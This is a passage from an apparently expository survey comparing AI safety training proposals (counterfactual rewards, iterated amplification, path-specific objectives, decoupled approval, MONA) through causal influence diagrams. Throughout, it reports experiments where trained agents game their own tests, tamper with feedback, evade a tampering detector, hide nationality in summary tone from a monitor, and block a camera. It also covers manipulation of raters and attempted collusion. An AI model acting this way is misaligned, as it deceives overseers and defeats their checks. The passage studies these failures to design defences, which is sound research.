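Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one, assuming that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them. The result covers goals that arise within the predictor, but not ordinary mistakes or misuse. They specify what dataset preparation must achieve but do not give a complete algorithm for it.

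### Counterfactual reward functions

Counterfactual scoring can also protect a reward function that people update while an agent acts. Everitt and colleagues propose that the agent predict which reward function would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximise that function in the actual world. This is another form of uninfluenceable learning.

The diagram is again a twin network. Let Θ̃ₜ be the reward parameters at time t in the counterfactual world, where the safe policy chooses the actions. The reward is

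Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ),

where Sₜ is the actual state. The agent can raise its reward by improving the actual state, but changing the actual reward function has no effect on Θ̃ₜ. The only possible reason to influence the actual function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This result needs the same three assumptions as the earlier solutions to reward-function tampering.

In the rocks-and-diamonds world, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds and a penalty for rocks. It therefore prefers the plan that delivers only the diamond to the other two plans compared earlier.

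The method also removes the gain from steering the rater in the market-reports example. If the safe policy is to do honest work in the first step, the counterfactual reward model is never trained on feedback from a misled rater.

How well this works depends on the choice of safe policy. If the safe policy were to stand still at the start, the user would never correct the reward function, and the agent would collect rocks. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, the user might forbid stacking rocks by the door only after seeing the agent do it. An agent following the safe policy would never have stacked them, so the counterfactual reward function lacks the new rule.

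According to Everitt and colleagues, a counterfactual agent has one advantage over the direct learning used in CIRL, which is that it doesn't depend on the designers' model of how feedback relates to preferences. It only needs to predict how feedback changes the reward function, and it can learn this from experience if the process works the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Both methods can require a lot of computation.

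### Iterated amplification

Supervised learning needs labels, and for many important questions nobody can supply them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose that people produce labels with help from the system in training. The method, iterated amplification, repeats four steps:

1. A person receives a question and breaks it into subquestions.
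2. Copies of the current system answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. Supervised learning trains the system to give that answer directly.

The improved system can then help with harder questions. A person comparing two plans for a city's public transport might ask about their costs, usefulness and risks. Later, the system could help break the usefulness question into questions about capacity, delays and which groups of passengers would benefit. How the person combines the answers conveys value judgements, such as how much disruption is acceptable, that nobody has written down as a reward function.

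Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, with a program in place of the person. In one, the system had to work out where an item would end up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The program could split 12 shuffles into 6 and then 6 more, and so on down to a single shuffle, which it could look up. A second model learned to imitate how the program divided questions, so the program had to help only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem.

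The trained systems learned almost as quickly as systems trained on the true answers, which needed tens of millions of examples. The experiments support the claim that learning to divide a problem can take far less data than learning to solve it. They do not test whether people can divide real problems, such as choosing a transport plan, into parts that copies of a system can answer separately.

In the diagram, Â is the answer the person assembles and A is the new system's answer. Arrows lead from the subanswers to Â and from both A and Â to the reward, but no arrow leads from A to Â. The new system can increase its reward only by matching Â, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Â or on the person who assembles it.

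This requires the person to assemble the answer without seeing the new system's attempt. If the person instead edits the system's draft, the draft affects the target. The system could then match the target by writing something the person would leave unchanged, whether or not it was right.

In iterated amplification, copies of the system supply the subanswers used to produce its training targets, so its present behaviour affects its future targets. It might make those targets easier to predict by giving simpler subanswers. Each supervised update treats the current target as fixed, so it does not reward this. A developer who trained several systems and kept the best predictor could accidentally reward this behaviour.

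### Replacing imitation with approval

Christiano and colleagues expect that in many applications the system would instead be trained to maximise a reward function learned from the person and their AI helpers. The person then judges the system's answer rather than writing one for the system to imitate. If J is this judgement, the path A → J → R now permits an instrumental control incentive on J, as in reward modelling.

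The difference matters most for answers that a person would never write but might approve of. The table gives invented figures for three possible reports on the transport plans.

| Report | How often the person would write it | Person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comparison | 70% | 7 |
| Vague comparison | 30% | 5 |
| Persuasive but misleading case for one plan | 0% | 9 |

A perfect imitator writes clear and vague reports in the same proportions as the person does, so its average rating is 6.4, whereas a system that maximises the rating always writes the misleading report. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise users' satisfaction may manipulate them into giving high ratings.

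Imitation has a drawback too, because the system reproduces the vague reports as well as the clear ones. If the misleading report were impossible, rewarding the system for approval would produce a clear report every time. It could also produce answers that the person and their helpers would recognise as good but could not have written themselves.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a scheme that keeps imitation as the training target and adds oversight. Each time the target changes, the person inspects the current system with that system's help. If developers use the verdicts only to decide whether to stop training, the updates still don't reward the system for pleasing the inspector. If they train on the verdicts, or restart training until a system passes, they again select for whatever makes the inspector approve.

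An imitator can still manipulate people if the person it imitates would. Bengio and colleagues argue that learning to imitate human writing plausibly leads a system to imitate human drives. A system trained to predict a salesperson's replies will learn sales tactics, even though its training never rewards it for making a sale.

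## Objectives that leave out some causal paths

In both current-reward-function optimisation and the counterfactual oracle, the designers identify a causal path that the agent should not exploit and change the reward to exclude it. The agent's actions still have all their usual effects, but those along that path no longer affect its reward.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turned this idea into a general method. Designers specify a variable that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, and train it on an objective that ignores whatever the agent gains through that variable.

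### Delicate variables

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Nobody can write a good reward function for them, and it may be wrong to try. In other cases the designers know what they want but cannot reward it. A penalty for editing the reward program is useless if the agent can remove the penalty. The law may also forbid a trading system from deliberately moving the price of an asset.

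The method divides the state of the world at time t into a delicate part, Zₜ, and the rest, Sₜ. In the ordinary diagram, the action Aₜ and both parts of the state have arrows to Sₜ₊₁ and Zₜ₊₁, and both parts affect the reward. The method deletes every arrow from an action or from S to a later Z. No directed path then leads from the agent's decision to Z, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

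Deleting arrows from a drawing does not change the world, so the objective has to do the work. Let a be an action the agent is considering and ā a default action. The two objectives are

ordinary: E[U(a)]

path-specific: E[U(a, Z(ā))].

The path-specific objective is the expected utility if the agent takes action a but the delicate variable develops as it would have done under ā. This is the nested hypothetical from the definition of an instrumental control incentive. There, it serves to detect the part of the utility that comes from influencing a variable. Here, the agent trains on what is left after removing that part. (The formal definition also subtracts the utility of the default action, but this is the same for every a and does not affect the choice.)

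In a small test world, an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person stands on the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into a river. The person's position is the delicate variable, and the path-specific objective holds it fixed at "on the path".

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Reward with a penalty of 11 for pushing |
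|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, while an agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way. A penalty for pushing would work just as well here, but only because the designers thought of pushing and could specify how bad it was. The agent with the path-specific objective can still respond to events, so it takes the short way if the person has already fallen in for some other reason.

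However, the objective does not protect the person. In this world, delay does not lower the score, so an agent that pushes the person in and then takes the long way also scores 1. The agent has no reason either to push the person or to avoid doing so.

### What the designers must know

To use the method, the designers need an estimate of how the delicate variable would develop under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. The most principled is to choose a policy the designers trust and simulate what would happen if the agent followed it. They can also write a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its present value. For example, a reader's interest in football might rise during a World Cup whatever a recommender shows. Holding the interest at its earlier level would make the system undervalue football articles, while a good simulation would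 include the rise. Whichever estimate the designers use, it must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence the variable.

Designers cannot estimate the objective from experiments alone when an action has effects over several steps. The next state, S₁, may affect the reward both directly and through the later delicate state Z₂, and the objective counts only the direct effect. Measuring the objective in a real trial would require S₁ to have its actual value for the direct path and its default value for the path through Z₂ at the same time. A simulator can compute both. Outside a simulator, the designers have to make further assumptions about causes, and any error in those assumptions becomes an error in the objective.

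Designers also have to draw the causal graph, decide which variables are delicate, and at least partly observe those variables, which is difficult when they are somebody's beliefs. Deciding what counts as delicate is partly an ethical choice.

Several earlier proposals are special cases of objectives that leave out some causal paths. Current-reward-function optimisation holds the reward function at its present value. A counterfactual reward function is the one that would have developed under a safe policy, and the redesigned recommender holds the user's original opinion fixed.

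### Preferences that change anyway

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built, where selection among recommenders had sped up the shift in users' interests. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy so that it measured how well each recommender would have done if preferences had developed without its influence.

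Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Simulating a default policy, which here recommended articles at random, worked slightly better than the two simpler estimates. Rotating recommenders between copies of the environment, which Krueger and colleagues had tried, reduced drift at first but increased it later. Farquhar and colleagues explain that rotation slowed learning early on but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and that accurate recommendations themselves change preferences in this simulation.

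The drift also continued under the path-specific objective. Users in the simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose at random changed their preferences somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a safety condition they call stability, which requires that actions not aimed at the variable be unlikely to have harmful side effects. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but survives careless handling.

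Stability is hard to establish because no number of harmless examples proves it, while a single harmful one disproves it. Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for a well-isolated reward program, or for political preferences that already withstand pressure from many sides. They add that the second assumption could fail if the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be the ones that radicalise them.

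### Separating an action from its own feedback

The method needs a model of the world good enough to predict what would have happened to the delicate variable. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) presents a method that doesn't need such a model when the delicate variable is the mechanism that delivers feedback.

The agent learns from approval, a person's rating of how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for those consequences, the agent trains only on the immediate rating, which is called myopic optimisation. Myopic optimisation does not by itself prevent tampering, because an action may corrupt the rating the agent is about to receive for it.

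In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, a, and asks the person to rate the other, k. Training then uses the rating to adjust only the probability of k. If a corrupts the rating, the error affects the update to k, which was drawn independently of a, so it does not systematically favour a.

In an invented example, an honest action deserves a rating of 1, and a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 5 to the rating that follows it. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

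| Source of the rating | Average rating, honest action | Average rating, tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| The action the agent carried out | 1 | 5 |
| A separate query | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| A separate query, but tampering raises only its own rating | 1 | 2.5 |

With a separate query, tampering raises both averages by the same amount and the honest action keeps its lead of 1. The general proof works the same way. Let δ(k) be the true rating of the query and c the error that the executed action causes. A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters in proportion to

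(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k),

where ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Since a and k are independent, the average contribution of c is E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption.

The proof assumes that the error is the same whichever action the agent asks about. The last row of the table breaks this assumption, and tampering again gets the higher average rating. This result depends on how often the agent tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average rating for tampering is 5p, which exceeds 1 only when p is above 0.2. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suggest that decoupling may still work where actions that raise their own ratings are rare enough.

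They tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world encoded the feedback (a reward or a rating), and the agent could push the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
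|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row gives the rate at which an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from doing so, and decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. The detector had worked well on an ordinary agent, but one trained against it learned to alternate between the blocks and move each a little at a time. That agent tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

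The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment assumes an accurate overseer. Decoupling could make it harder for human overseers to be accurate, because they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

The approval agents without decoupling tampered with blocks that they met on the way to the apples, but did not go looking for blocks. Myopic optimisation had removed their incentive to create opportunities for tampering, but they still had an incentive to take any that arose.

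### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a paper from Google DeepMind, builds a training method on this effect. The paper divides reward hacking into two types. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions, none of which is enough alone, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its absence. MONA aims to prevent only multi-step hacks, which people may find much harder to recognise.

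An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action aₜ in state sₜ to maximise

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ᵗ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)],

where the sum runs over all later steps j and γ is the discount factor. A MONA agent instead maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

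In the market-reports example, an ordinary agent steers the rater if enough steps follow. A MONA agent compares only the first step's rewards, which are 6 for honest work and 0 for steering. It therefore does honest work regardless of how many steps follow, unless the overseer's forecast favours steering.

The paper's main theorem states that a MONA agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive only on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, instead of on all the states and rewards that follow. Here sᵢ must be the state that the action produces, because the proof uses the path aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢ. In the objectives above, sᵢ would be the state in which the agent chooses aᵢ, which aᵢ cannot affect. In the notation of the earlier diagrams, where Aₜ leads to Sₜ₊₁, the result is as follows.

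| Variable | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Next state, Sₜ₊₁ | incentive permitted | incentive permitted |
| Reward and approval for this step | incentive permitted | incentive permitted |
| States from Sₜ₊₂ onwards | incentive permitted | none |
| Rewards and approval for later steps | incentive permitted | none |

The theorem says that the agent "has" these incentives, but its proof relies on the path test, so "permitted" is the accurate word.

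The important remaining incentive is to influence approval. If B is the overseer's belief about the action, the path A → B → rᴬ is still there. The MONA paper acknowledges that the agent can gain by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two experiments with language models, both methods used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether the reward for a later step could reinforce an earlier one. Those experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which newer models have long surpassed.

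In the programming experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

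After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The results were similar across ten runs of each method. The reward for the tests did not penalise narrow ones, so the MONA agent also had little reason to write varied tests, but it gained nothing from making the tests easier for its code to pass.

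In the second experiment, the agent summarised each loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers had built the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's finances predicted that decision 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

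The MONA agent came close to this limit, and the ordinary agent exceeded it. Neither received a significant penalty from the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. One application came from a teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses. When it said she was Welsh, the agent described her debts as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the agent stressed how little money she had left. Swapping nationalities this way greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but not the MONA agent's.

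In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment still shows that reward from a later decision can teach a model to hide information in its text, but this run makes it weak evidence that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding.

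The third environment was a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1, and each step cost 0.01. The designers wanted the agent to deliver one box, after which a camera would see it and end the episode. The agent could instead block the camera with a box and then deliver both. To simulate approval, the researchers computed a policy that did the task as intended and used that policy's value for each state.

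Here the researchers could vary how many steps ahead the agent optimised. It delivered a single box when the horizon was one step, but blocked the camera when the horizon was longer. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some horizons. With no approval, it also needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

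Besides keeping an agent from discovering the hack, MONA could correct one that had already learned it. When training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, MONA replaced the blocking with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach that behaviour from scratch.

The researchers also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, for example by hiding their spending limits in the size of their first bids, but they went back to ordinary bidding, so there was no lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

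### When approval depends on outcomes

MONA removes the incentive to control later states only if those states do not affect the approval. One seemingly sensible way to measure an action's usefulness is to have a frozen copy of the agent finish the task and score the result. The trained agent then cannot coordinate with its future self, because the copy that takes the later steps no longer learns.

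In the loan task, this brought the hack back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision. The diagram shows why:

A → summary → frozen model's decision → outcome → rᴬ.

The approval is an immediate reward, but the path to it runs through what happens later.

Another measurement helps explain why the frozen model was so easy to exploit. The researchers gave a frozen model the ordinary agent's summaries from different stages of training and compared its decisions with the agent's own. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, because any reader would respond to a favourable or unfavourable tone. The hack therefore did not at first require the agent to cooperate with itself. Later, the agent did much better than the frozen model, so it had learned to read signals of its own.

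The researchers describe a range of ways to produce approval, which become less safe as approval depends more on outcomes. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. This rules out plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. The overseer can instead predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching the agent continue. The researchers expect that this will often be the right choice.

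Giving the overseer a better forecaster allows more ambitious plans but introduces new risks. If the overseer of the loan agent consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without revealing why. Uesato and colleagues mention debate and iterated amplification as ways to improve approval, but these would create incentives of their own. In the extreme case, an overseer who observes the real outcome and rewards the action accordingly has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

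*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this range in the camera environment. Heath confirmed the original result using data that the MONA researchers had released from training a neural network. In those data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath also reran the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network, but did not independently replicate the neural-network result.

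The new part of his study replaces the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and another estimates the probability that it belongs to the hack. The approval is the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. With longer training, the agent could learn either to do the task as intended or to hack.

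### What short-sighted training costs

In theory, MONA need not make an agent less capable. If the approval equals the value that an optimal policy would go on to achieve, the MONA agent is also optimal. If the approval equals the value that an expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation. Both results assume perfect optimisation and apply only to performance on the specified reward.

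Real overseers do not know the value of every action. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players thought was a mistake but that later proved brilliant. An overseer would probably have given that move low approval, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a plan that nobody understands may be either brilliant or a hack, and MONA discourages both.

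In 2025, the researchers judged that this drawback outweighed MONA's benefits for the systems of the time, whose reward hacking developers could usually detect and correct. They recommended MONA where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable, and for future systems that developers could no longer monitor well enough. They compared training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. For example, an ordinary agent that earns money by sending malicious code might learn to compress the code so that a scanner misses it. A MONA agent gains nothing from compressing the code unless doing so makes the action look more useful to the overseer.

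A developer can compromise by optimising over a few steps instead of one. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacks more likely, but neither is guaranteed. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. A short-sighted agent can also carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to earn immediate reward, and then learn to exploit it.

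Single-step hacks remain possible however short the agent's optimization horizon is. In the programming experiment, a MONA agent could still earn full marks for its code by listing the expected answer to each test. Whether a hack takes one step or several depends on what counts as a step. For an agent that controls a computer, one step might be a single click or an instruction to run a whole marketing campaign. If the overseer approves the campaign in one decision, the agent can prepare and carry out a hack within it, and MONA does nothing to discourage this. The researchers therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but acknowledge that this may severely limit highly capable systems. MONA also doesn't rule out long-term plans that a model pursues for reasons other than its reward in this training.

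Decoupled approval can help with some of the hacks that fit within a single step. If an approved instruction starts a long series of actions that corrupts the feedback, a myopic agent that receives feedback on that instruction can still gain from the corruption. Uesato and colleagues give this as a reason to combine decoupling with myopic training. Decoupling protects the rating from corruption after the agent acts, but an overseer can still read the proposed instruction and wrongly believe it is a good idea.

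## The proposals compared

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, published in 2019 by Tom Everitt, Ramana Kumar, Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg of DeepMind, was the first paper to compare these proposals. They compared what they called frameworks, which are ways of building or training a system or placing it in an environment, and left out the details of particular algorithms. Of their thirteen diagrams, seven show agents that act in the world over many steps, and six show systems that answer questions. One of the six shows comprehensive AI services, Eric Drexler's picture of many narrow systems, each with its own decision and reward, whose outputs feed into one another.

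The user's preferences determine the reward directly in CIRL, but only through the feedback data in reward modelling. Supervised learning and the counterfactual oracle both break the path by which an answer could influence its own reward through its effects on the world.

Much of the comparison was informal. Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg inferred incentives from only a few of the diagrams, mainly those for changeable reward functions and self-fulfilling predictions, and they offered no proofs. Later papers supplied many of the missing results and the assumptions behind them, so a fuller comparison is now possible.

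### Where each agent can gain

In the table below, "yes" means that, under the proposal's diagram, the agent could gain by influencing the variable. A dash means that the proposal has no such variable or that there is no "no" answer to explain. A user's corrections count as feedback.

| Proposal | Reward function | Feedback or judgement | Overseer's beliefs or preferences | Other agents | Its own later situation | What each "no" rests on |
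|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Current-reward-function optimisation, TI-considering | yes, to preserve it | yes, to avoid correction | yes, to avoid correction | – | yes | – |
| Current-reward-function optimisation, TI-ignoring | no | no | not to affect corrections | – | yes | The reward function is private, and the reward depends only on the state |
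| Reward modelling | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
| Recursive reward modelling | yes | yes | yes | yes, the helpers | yes | – |
| CIRL | no | yes | beliefs yes, preferences no | – | yes | The person's preferences are fixed and determine the reward directly |
| Debate | no | yes | yes | yes, the opponent | only within the debate | Each debate is a separate game, and the judge does not learn from it |
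| Counterfactual oracle | no | no | no | no | no | Nobody reads the answers that earn reward or puts the question to another oracle, and the scoring system is secure |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | no | no | no | no | no | The person writes the target without seeing the new system's answer, and nobody selects among systems |
| Path-specific objective | unless delicate | unless delicate | unless delicate | unless delicate | yes | The estimate of how the delicate variable would develop does not depend on the agent's action |
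| Decoupled approval | no | not through the action it carries out | yes | – | no | Corruption shifts every rating equally, and training uses only the immediate rating |
| MONA | only within one step | for this step only | yes | – | next state only | The approval does not depend on outcomes |

CIRL is meant to make misleading the person pointless, but its row in the table still has a "yes" for the person's beliefs, because those beliefs affect how the person acts on the world. Reward modelling has the same "yes", but the CIRL agent, unlike the reward modelling agent, has a reason to influence those beliefs only if it expects a result the person would prefer. The table cannot show this difference, which depends on what the reward measures.

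In the recursive row, extra help for the overseer removes no "yes" and adds one. Ward, Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion about debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*. They treat all three as training on the person's feedback, so their conclusion does not apply to amplification by imitation.

Removing incentives can also make an agent less useful, so a row full of "no" is not automatically better. Koen Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that a designer can make an agent indifferent to anything by deleting all its utility nodes, but the reward would then no longer guide its behaviour. Reward still guides the counterfactual oracle, but the oracle can learn only from answers that nobody reads. An imitator can learn only what the person and their helpers can already produce.

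### From the reward function to the evaluator

Many of the proposals move the control incentive to a new target instead of removing it. If people's judgements replace an editable reward program, for example, the agent can gain by influencing those judgements. The proposals differ most in what counteracts the incentive once it has moved.

Debate relies on an opponent, CIRL on the agent's uncertainty about its goal, and MONA on a short horizon. Each can fail because a judge may believe a false objection, a CIRL agent may become wrongly certain, and a MONA agent can still mislead the overseer about the present step. Only imitation leaves the agent nothing to gain by influencing the evaluator, because the person chooses the label before seeing the agent's answer.

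Replacing imitation with approval removes that last protection. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* warns that a system trained for approval might hide facts during oversight, or make its internal workings harder to read if inspectors examine them. But the system also helps the person evaluate its successor, and the overview suggests that training for approval might improve this oversight by making the system a more informative helper.

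Inspecting the network also leaves the evaluator on the path. If a person bases feedback on interpretability tools, which try to work out what a network is computing, then according to Ward and colleagues the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the person and gains another to mislead the tools. This follows only if the network's internal activity counts as a decision. They argue that it does, because a different feedback policy would train different activity into the network but would not change how that activity produces behaviour.

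An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward when the user's preferences end up different from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. This seems to oppose manipulation more directly, but it also gives the agent a reason to control those preferences. If a user would develop an interest in opera after seeing one of the agent's recommendations, the agent has a reason to prevent it. A path-specific objective gives the agent no reason to cause or prevent the new interest.

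Ward and colleagues consider combining the methods, because a path-specific objective does not prevent accidental effects such as echo chambers. Adding an impact penalty would limit those effects but bring back the incentive to keep the user's preferences from changing. A combination can therefore have an incentive that one of its parts was meant to remove, so it has to be analysed as a new design.

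### Debate as the source of approval

One promising combination uses debate to produce the approval that MONA relies on. The *MONA* paper compares the strategies people can understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Scalable oversight widens that area, and MONA keeps the agent inside it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats better oversight and short-sighted training as complementary.

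Suppose an agent proposes an action A, a critic responds with a statement C, and the overseer then makes a judgement J of how useful the action will be. J determines the approval rᴬ. The agent also receives an immediate reward rᴵ, which depends on the next state S′. Training adjusts the agent to increase only rᴵ + rᴬ for this step. Three paths remain:

A → J → rᴬ

A → C → J → rᴬ

A → S′ → rᴵ

A no longer has a path to the rewards of later steps, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a hack that would raise those rewards. It can still gain by making the action look useful, or by proposing one that the critic cannot easily attack. The critic has its own path, C → J → critic's reward, and gains by lowering the approval of both good and bad actions.

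In the market-reports example, debate can correct the overseer's mistake or leave it in place. Honest work earned 6 in the first step and steering the rater earned 0. Suppose the agent describes the steering as a lesson in house style, and the overseer believes this and gives it an approval of 10, against 3 for honest work. A short-sighted agent then chooses steering, with a total of 10 against 9. If a critic explains how the lesson would affect later ratings and the approval for steering falls to 2, honest work wins by 9 to 2. If the critic doesn't notice the trick and persuades the overseer that honest work has no lasting value, steering wins by 10 to 6.

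Debate could weaken the combination in two ways. *MONA* suggests that an agent might explain its action before receiving approval, but warns that this can make single-step hacking more likely. A debate consists largely of such explanations. A developer might also want to settle debates by what actually happened, since outcomes are harder to dispute. The approval would then depend on S′ and everything after it, which is how the hack returned in the loan experiment.

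A short horizon does not rule out collusion either. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that choose as if their own policy shaped the other agent's policy. Two such agents might cooperate against the overseer even if each cares only about the present step. Whether they would gain from this depends on the goals they have learned, because the game as designed is zero-sum.

The evidence for each half of the combination comes from separate experiments. The debate experiments rewarded whole answers, and the MONA experiments took their approval from a single rater or a computed policy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that methods that limit what an agent optimises have generally not been tested in frontier systems, and that short-sighted training with approval is the notable exception. It adds that a highly powerful agent could still exploit the approval.

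### How the drawing affects the comparison

Even in an accurate causal diagram, the modeller can choose to merge or split variables. Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg (2019) give the example of a reward program, which can be part of the world-state node or have its own node.

If the program is part of the state, the path A → S → R covers both doing the task and rewriting the program. The merged diagram for a TI-ignoring agent then permits an incentive on the merged node, even though the agent gains nothing from changing the program. If the program has its own node, the diagram has no path from A to R through it. Merging nodes can therefore make a safer design look the same as an unsafe one. But merging cannot remove a path, so if an accurate coarse diagram rules out an incentive, any accurate diagram that splits its nodes rules it out too.

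A diagram can't be used to analyse a variable that it leaves out. The 2019 diagram of recursive reward modelling has no separate nodes for the helpers. Its designers tried treating them as separate agents but found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight. Ward, Everitt and colleagues later gave a helper its own node, which revealed the incentive to deceive that helper.

Charlie Steiner raised a broader objection when the 2019 paper appeared on an online forum. He argued that each box in a diagram stands for a complicated function, and that readers usually learn much more about an AI system from what is inside the boxes than from how they are connected. He also thought the diagrams divided up the proposals in different ways, so those for CIRL and iterated amplification were not comparable. He suggested that if readers need the text to understand a diagram, the text may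 be enough.

The researchers replied that they had split and merged nodes several times to highlight what mattered most in each proposal. They agreed that CIRL and amplification were unlike each other, but attributed this to the proposals themselves. In CIRL, roughly, the agent somehow infers preferences from actions, while amplification specifies what to train the system on. They said that drawing the diagrams made this difference easier to notice. They also preferred causal diagrams to informal drawings of information flow because causal diagrams have an exact mathematical meaning.

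This reply explains the mismatch but does not remove it. The "no" for CIRL's reward function describes an agent that already pursues the person's true preferences and leaves open how to train one, whereas the "no" for MONA's later states describes a training rule that a developer can run today. The rows also overlap, because *MONA* counts the redesigned recommender, which has a path-specific objective, as a special case of its method. The table is therefore more reliable for finding what a design still rewards than for ranking the designs.

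### Two agents with the same diagram

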